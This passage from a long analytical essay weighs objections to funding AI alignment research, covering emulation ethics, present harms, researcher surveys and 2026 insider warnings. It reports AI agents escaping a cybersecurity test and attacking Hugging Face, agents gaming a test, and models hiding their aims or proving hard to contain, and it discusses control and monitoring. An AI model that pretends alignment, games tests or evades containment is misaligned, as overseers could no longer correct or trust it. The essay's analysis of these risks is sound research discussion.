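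OpenMind might try to make up for all this by giving Emma a lot of pleasure, but Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. And pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the versions that OpenMind deleted. OpenMind might instead argue that a less ethical rival will build emulations if it doesn't, but if every company reasons that way, together they create the race they use to justify building emulations. Getting Emma's consent would also be difficult, because OpenMind would have to shape her mind before she could agree to the shaping, and some of the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

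Today's models are not brain emulations, so Bradley and Saad extend the argument to Antony, an imagined AI system of 2030 that descends from current models and has features that some theories associate with consciousness. They don't claim that Antony would definitely be conscious, because even a small chance would matter. If there were only a 1% chance that Emma could be wronged, 10 billion years of testing would still amount to 100 million expected years of wrongful testing, or more than a million human lifetimes. This calculation treats every year as equally bad, but the total would be alarming even if most of the years were harmless.

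They still say there is "strong moral reason to align such systems if one creates them", because an unaligned one could be catastrophic for people. They advise against creating systems that may have moral standing until someone works out how to align them decently. They tentatively suggest banning some designs, giving legal protection to AI systems that may have interests, and imposing a tax that rises both with a system's signs of consciousness and with how badly its owner treats it. They also want more funding for research on AI safety and consciousness, partly because it might show that some useful systems have no interests to harm.

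Sekatskaya's objection to forced alignment doesn't depend on consciousness. She argues that threatening to destroy a capable agent unless it accepts your values works only if it wants to survive and you can always overpower and outsmart it. Otherwise, the threat teaches it to pretend. She thinks AI might discover the same morality as humans by itself, but would have little reason to follow that morality if people used it to suppress the AI's autonomy. She prefers a contract that gives both sides reasons to cooperate. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly mention giving AI systems some control over their own values to encourage cooperation, but also raise the option of not building such systems.

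A contract is attractive while each side needs the other, but an AI that could easily overpower humanity would have no selfish reason to keep its promises. People would therefore want to know beforehand whether it valued keeping them, and finding that out is alignment research. Sekatskaya's argument is more useful as advice about methods. If punishment teaches models to hide their aims, researchers should look for training that doesn't depend on punishment.

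### Whether survival is enough

Even if AI is safe and treats everyone decently, people may use it badly. Companies mostly train models to do tasks such as writing code and drafting emails, because customers pay for that and the results are easy to judge. Customers don't pay for a more just society, so a world with reliable AI assistants could avoid extinction and still neglect wild animals, drift into wars or spend most of its wealth on trivial things.

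Soares is far more optimistic about success. He expects that an AI following humanity's ideal values, roughly what people would want after enough thought, would achieve at least 95% of the future's potential value. But this target is much more ambitious than the one most alignment researchers are working on.

If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve 20% of the future's potential, the expected result is 18% of that potential. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the result, while raising the share achieved by one point adds 0.9. On these figures, improving the future is worth more than protecting it, unless a one-point improvement is at least four and a half times as hard to achieve as a one-point increase in survival. If survivors would achieve 95% of the potential, the two gains are worth about the same.

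One possible solution is to let a very capable AI work out people's ideal values and act on them. An AI could help people think, but if it did all their deciding for them, it would take away some of what they value. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) discusses a smaller version of the proposal, in which AI chooses scientists' research questions, and compares it to an election. Even if a computer could predict the result perfectly, people would still need to vote, because the winner's authority comes from the voting and the arguments beforehand.

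This is a good argument for funding moral philosophy and better institutions alongside alignment, but not instead of it, at least while there is a substantial chance that people will lose control of AI. If they do, they won't be able to use the philosophy or the institutions.

### Which objections reach the research itself

An objection to the choice of values is an argument against alignment research itself only if success would be useless or harmful whatever values people chose. Disagreement over values, cruelty to animals and a disappointing future don't meet that condition, because each is a reason to aim at something better. The danger of tyrants is a reason not to make obedience easy to obtain and universal. Emma's treatment is first a reason not to build her, and then a reason not to align her in particular ways.

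Two objections do apply to alignment research itself. A total utilitarian who expects unaligned machines to be happy has little reason to fund it, and someone who cares mostly about preventing suffering may fear that it will produce near misses. A donor can't consistently rely on both, because the first assumes that unaligned AI would fill the universe with conscious minds, while the second rests partly on the assumption that it would create few.

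## The objection that present harms should come first

Many critics of alignment research are more concerned about people whom AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased hiring software, workers under constant surveillance, pensioners who lose their savings to scammers using cloned voices, and the poorly paid people who label data for AI companies. These critics think that money and attention devoted to a hypothetical catastrophe come at the expense of these people, and that talk of catastrophe benefits the companies doing the harm.

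The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the best-known version of this objection in a 2024 paper. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while using the language of safety to avoid accountability. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar complaint about the attack on Hugging Face in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She calls the story of rogue machines a distraction from OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions, and thinks it lets OpenAI escape blame while advertising its models as unstoppable.

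The objection combines three claims:

- Attention and money are limited, so concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms.
- Harms that are certainly happening matter more than harms that may never happen.
- The movement behind alignment research has bad values, so nobody should trust its priorities.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various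 risks. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their ratings:

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000, US) | Study 2 (3,000, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

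\* Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

Only the 0.42 drop in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence of what people think just after reading a few headlines. But someone can rate both kinds of risk as very serious, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. So *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it treats them as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

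Existential risk doesn't seem to be getting more public attention than present harms, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships. Existential risk doesn't dominate among researchers either, since only 3% in one survey named it as their main worry.

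Experts' time is scarcer than the public's concern, and arguing about AI's future has taken some of it away from present harms. Two leading sceptics of superintelligence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, became known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter about AI's present failings. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, and think people can stay in control without drastic measures. The essay was so influential that five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they announced that they would write less about present harms and more about AI's medium-term future.

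### Who loses the money

Whether alignment research takes money from other work on AI depends on what its funders would otherwise support. An effective altruist who stopped funding alignment would probably fund bednets or pandemic defences, not audits of hiring software, so people who face discrimination lose little when that donor funds alignment. In a government's research budget, however, alignment can compete directly with work on present harms. If a ministry has £10 million for research on AI risks and spends £8 million of it on controlling superintelligence, only £2 million is left for fraud, discrimination and surveillance combined.

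Narayanan and Kapoor would spend more of such a budget on studying how people misuse AI in practice. They complain that researchers know very little about this, and that the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover only the cases journalists notice. Research on misuse, such as a survey of fraud victims, could easily compete for the same grant as alignment research, such as a proof about debate.

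Alignment research can also add to present harms. According to TIME, Gebru and her colleagues study the industry's dependence on poorly paid, insecure workers, many of them in the global South. If an alignment team that trains models on human feedback doubles its raters' pay, it can afford half as many ratings. It should still pay them decently, because those who create a danger are responsible for protecting others from it.

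However, both kinds of research are tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. A tenth of one per cent of Anthropic's yearly computing bill would be about $40 million, which could pay for many audits without reducing alignment grants.

The sharpest conflict is over regulation. If a few companies hold all the powerful models, governments can watch them more easily, which helps against a system that might escape control. But this also concentrates power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the greater danger if AI is a normal technology. They would rather encourage competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They doubt that compromise can work in regulation, but call it "healthy" in research funding. A government can't both ban and encourage the release of the same model, but it can fund studies of both hidden aims and fraud.

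### Two fields that seldom meet

Researchers treat these concerns as separate fields. AI safety research deals roughly with loss of control and deception, while AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and present harm to society. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two fields are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords from the two fields, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers.

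Of these papers, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords, and 609, or 9.5%, used both. Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field.

The nearly equal totals are some evidence against the view that safety has crowded out ethics, at least at conferences. But the comparison is rough, because some of the conferences specialise in ethics and the count excludes journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

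The fields may also be closer than the 83% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller stress that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. Their best evidence of separation is that chains of up to five links connect only 16.9% of safety researchers with ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

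This suggests that the two fields miss chances to share work, though it doesn't show that one takes the other's money. Both need interpretability, because ethics researchers want to explain an automated decision to the person it affects and safety researchers want to know what a model is really doing. Both also need ways for people to supervise systems too complex to check line by line. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attacks on its safeguards and treat different groups fairly at the same time.

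A hospital tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe shows how close present harms and alignment problems can be. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the disease yet. Like the agents that collected flags without exploiting anything, the tool scored well in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. Better methods for seeing what a model relies on would protect patients now and could help reveal hidden aims in a stronger system later.

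Alignment research and work on present harms can share a method, but researchers still have to choose where to use it. A team that spends a year looking for hidden aims in Claude can't spend that year studying a bank's lending software. A funder who wants to support both kinds of work has to ask which models the team will study, because "interpretability" on a grant application could mean either.

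### Whether certain harms come first

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful reason for giving catastrophe less weight. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observation probably won't settle the chance of nuclear war.

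Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. They expect a system that takes orders too literally to fail at small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. For example, people would stop using a robot that robbed a shop because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly. They think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance are much more worrying.

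But the asteroid is a good argument for research. Although the risk from YR4 was speculative, astronomers measured its path and learned that it would miss. If research can show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, people should want the answer before deciding whether to spend heavily on defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they include more funding for research on AI risks among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and objects to giving "speculative" risks low priority at all.

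People can also be sure that a harm exists without being sure that a remedy will work. Fraudsters certainly use AI, but the next £1 million of fraud research may not stop any of them. A fair comparison has to be based on what each grant would change, as in the argument from neglectedness.

People whom AI has already wronged have a kind of priority that doesn't depend on the odds of future harm. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the bank owes that person a remedy, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller describe a fear of "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until nobody is worried about the future. Such a delay would be wrong, and spending on alignment doesn't excuse it. But the duty to provide a remedy falls mainly on the bank, the software's developer and the government that lets them use it, not on a donor who had no part in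 the decision.

Work on present harms might lower that risk too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If nobody in a country trusted the news, for instance, people there would find it harder to agree on what to do about a dangerous AI system. The paper is meant as a first step and leaves it to later research to estimate how likely such effects are, so it gives longtermists a reason to consider this work but doesn't help them decide how much to spend on it.

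### What the sceptics say after the events of 2026

Before July 2026, it was easier to treat loss of control as a future problem. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American after the attack on Hugging Face that "this is no longer an academic topic". The damage was limited, but it affected real companies.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They think their broader view has held up, because the AI agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

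They now see an urgent need for measures to prevent loss of control, but would put additional funding into control rather than alignment. Control means methods that stop an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are wrong, such as cutting off its internet access or monitoring it. They want research on better methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that people use them.

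This argument is convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have prevented it, and securing a system costs less than changing an attacker's aims. The argument is less convincing for stronger systems. Monitoring an agent works only if someone can recognise misbehaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that this is getting harder. The AI Futures Project also denies that control without alignment is enough. A sensible funder would support both control and alignment, and would ask why companies aren't already using the methods they have.

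Khlaaf has a good point about precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI's were inadequate. She also says the models have no autonomy or intent, but her complaint doesn't depend on that claim. A dog's owner is still to blame when it bites a child, even if the dog acted on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Talk of rogue AI may flatter OpenAI's engineers, but it hasn't shielded the company from criticism. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the incidents as fierce, and credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

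Some spending protects people from both criminals and rogue AI agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan called for better cyber defences at schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. A hospital with secure computers is safer from a ransomware gang today and from a swarm of AI agents next year. This spending isn't alignment research, though, so the two still compete for public money.

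### The values behind the research

Gebru and Torres object to the people as well as the priorities. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives and sharper minds. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics, and think that racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people remain widespread in the movement.

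Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected set of beliefs. It certainly obscures a difference that matters to a funder. Torres has written that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but effective altruists fund much of the alignment research outside companies, while effective accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible.

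An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, and researchers now use correlations to expose racial bias. The case for alignment research to protect people alive today requires only that governments apply the same rules to AI as to air pollution, so it doesn't depend on longtermism, let alone transhumanism.

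A funder's values affect which projects get money. Someone who thinks 10²⁴ future lives are at stake may not notice a biased lending program, and a handful of like-minded donors provide much of the philanthropic money for alignment. This is a good reason to want more public funding and to include people who know about present harms on the panels that award it, but it doesn't show that the projects are bad.

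In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. People can measure how often a sepsis predictor fails because it has a specific job, but nobody can list all the jobs of a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument resembles Großmann's warning about open-ended conditions, and it is a serious reason to prefer narrower systems. But companies already sell general-purpose models, and as long as they do, someone has to find out how those models can fail.

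## How researchers rank the urgency of alignment research

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but very few name extinction as their biggest worry about AI. Both findings come from surveys of thousands of people. The findings are compatible because a person can think a danger deserves more work without it being their biggest worry.

### Support for more safety research

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with today. The table shows the share who answered "more" or "much more".

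| Year | Researchers in the survey | Wanted higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

The rise in support for more alignment research is more impressive than it looks. Respondents were comparing against the current level, and the field grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so someone whose views never changed should have become less likely to ask for more. However, different people answered each time.

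AI Impacts didn't ask respondents what should be cut to fund more safety research. Their answers therefore support premise 5, that too little of this research happens, but provide little evidence about premise 6, that capability research should not come first. The surveys also defined safety research broadly, as AI research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than extend capabilities. Their examples included policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits, so a respondent could want more "safety research" without caring much about alignment.

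The 2023 survey also described the alignment problem and asked about it directly. About 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. The question about the value of working on it today is closer to premise 6, and the answers don't favour alignment. Respondents could consistently hold these views, since a problem can be important and still too hard, or too far off, for extra work to achieve much. But they answered in autumn 2023, before researchers could study agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

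### The extinction question and its critics

The 2023 survey is better known for its question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those asked said 5% or more. Other respondents answered a version that gave people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Either the two groups differed by chance, or naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

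Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects complaints about the survey. Dietterich, one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, declined after reading the questions. He disliked the survey's "AI-doomer" perspective and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had taken money from funders connected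 with effective altruism.

Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. That is reasonable. The critics' points are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that many researchers take the risk seriously, because anyone who thought the idea was absurd could have answered zero. As for van Erven's complaint, the higher median for loss of control suggests that a more specific question might have produced more alarming answers.

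### Asking for one main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", because they thought that asking for predictions hid researchers' uncertainty. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, placing some answers in more than one.

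| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks. The team's summary, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion goes further than the question allows, because researchers can be concerned about a risk without naming it as their main worry. Most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their main worry about the house. The survey also had so many categories that even the most common worry got barely a tenth of the answers.

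The survey lists alignment in its own row, level with privacy and just below bias. It therefore doesn't show that researchers worry less about alignment than about any single present harm, though present harms combined far outnumber it.

The researchers were also positive about AI overall. Some 87% thought its benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. According to Tech Brew (2025), those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. This helps explain why headlines about AI researchers' views differ so much, since someone who sees both high risks and high benefits will sound like an optimist or a pessimist depending on the question.

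These answers are also old by the standards of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, in which 76% of 475 members of the main American AI society thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) is an academic's account of an October 2026 event that the safety non-profit FAR.AI organised. It reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

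### Tools or agents

Field wanted to know why experts disagree, and not only by how much. For Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 people with a background in machine learning rated their agreement with nine statements. Two-thirds of them were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single safety fellowship. The table gives average scores, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

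| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
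| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

About 77% agreed with the last statement and 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that public warnings go too far and still want colleagues to work on the problem. Industry researchers were the least likely to think safety work wastes time.

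The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off. People in the other expect advanced AI to be more like an agent that develops drives to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that advocates start by explaining such concepts.

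Explaining concepts such as instrumental convergence may reduce scepticism, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes it. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, and most people who study it professionally were already worried when they started. Some philosophers who know instrumental convergence very well think it predicts little. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so either side can argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

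### What safety specialists would fund

In February 2026, attendees of a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. That median is five times the conference authors' median, probably partly because people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on preventing it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and about 0.4% among people with excellent records of forecasting other events.

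Selection affects academics too. The academic at the FAR.AI event writes that colleagues avoided speculating about the future because the field had earned a bad reputation in earlier decades by promising too much. That caution protects a discipline from hype, but it also makes researchers slow to warn about a danger that hasn't arrived.

The specialists also rated whether the community working on existential risk should, at the current margin, put fewer or more resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeovers by humans with AI's help scored +0.78, and takeovers by misaligned AI scored −0.14. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only about 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked first.

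This is a judgement about marginal value, and the specialists may still consider alignment important. Technical safety research already gets much of the community's money, and memos from the summit described talented people as scarcer than funding. Specialists who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more to address misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned fairly strongly the other way.

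The result is still awkward for those who argue for funding alignment research, because one would expect these specialists to support it most. The evidence has weaknesses, since many attendees belong to the same intellectual circle and the reading list before the event included popular essays about human takeovers. Some may have assumed that more for one problem meant less for another. The attendees also answered five months before the attack on Hugging Face. But a donor who relies on these specialists to judge the size of the risk can't simply ignore their advice about where the next grant should go.

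### What company staff said and did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. The statement warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research.

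The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but had not agreed to use it. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier to sign. In the personal comments, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that people must slow down to survive. Readers cannot tell from the number of signatures how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign it.

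Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, went further in a September essay. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he called for stricter alignment and hoped companies would make a habit of slowing down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. At the time, OpenAI was aiming to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake.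 He also believed that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. In his account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so it is hard to accuse him of exaggerating for money.

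Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the resignation by writing that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best.

Others gave similar estimates:

- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
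- Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported.
- Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

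*Who Can Say No?* (2026) rightly stresses that warnings like Hubinger's come from insiders, many of whom know how the systems behave before the public does. But someone who thought the risk was 0.1% had little reason to post about it that week, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which gathered warnings from nine experts, couldn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed. The risk estimates are also personal guesses, and knowing a model well doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction.

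In late November, more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios about the mood inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. There is also debate about keeping the best models for internal use, although an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

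The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell what share of the staff "many" refers to, and people who talk to reporters are often the unhappy ones. Still, the report is better evidence than another estimate of extinction risk, because it is about what these people have seen in tests.

Opinion outside the companies seems to be moving the same way. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers wanted slower AI progress over the next five years and 38% wanted faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

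### The case for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone should stop trying to build superintelligence, because if anybody builds it with anything like current methods, all humans will die. Their argument starts with how developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training selects whatever internal machinery gets high scores, and nobody can tell from the scores what goals the system will have in new circumstances. Similarly, evolution favored people who ate energy-rich food, but people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be just as hard to predict from its training, and they think few of the goals it might have would require keeping humans alive.

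Some researchers argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence that escapes control won't let anyone try again. In their view, tests on weaker systems help less than they seem to, because those systems can't yet take over, and the first one that can will be in a situation that none of the tests reproduced. Engineers have a similar problem with a space probe, which they can't reach if it fails after launch, but losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone.

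They therefore want an international treaty that supervises powerful AI chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and restricts research into more efficient methods. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. During the halt, people might find ways to make humans more intelligent, to improve their chances of solving alignment.

Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical alignment research for years, but in 2024 it announced a shift towards policy and public communication because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A donor who agrees with its staff about the danger should probably fund work on a treaty before alignment research.

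The weakest part of the argument is its certainty. Lessons from weak systems may plausibly carry over badly to strong ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires them to carry over so badly that no amount of careful work helps. Belrose and Pope think training shapes values much more reliably than evolution did, and newer Claude models did behave better in Anthropic's simulated replication. That evidence makes near-certainty of doom hard to justify, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because it comes from systems that couldn't have taken over. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 99% may still want a halt, but has much more reason to also fund alignment research.

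### Slowing down, outside and inside the companies

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell think people can eventually build safe superhuman AI, but not at the current pace. Both signed the 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Russell said this was hardly a ban in the usual sense, since it would only require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might kill everyone. Bengio wants scientists to learn how to build systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, and is pursuing this at LawZero.

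Researchers who favor a ban on superintelligence think slowing down and alignment research complement each other. Alignment research would make use of the extra time, and the ban would keep companies from building superintelligence before that research is ready. These researchers also have a reason to shift money from ordinary alignment work on today's agents to work on different designs, which companies are unlikely to pay for.

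Hubinger, Pachocki and Amodei try to do both jobs inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Alignment researchers there can study the newest models and change how the next ones behave. But they also make a company racing to build more powerful AI seem more credible, and Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, which suggests that the arrangement relies more on hope than on a strategy.

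### Ordinary engineering, and doubts about the premise

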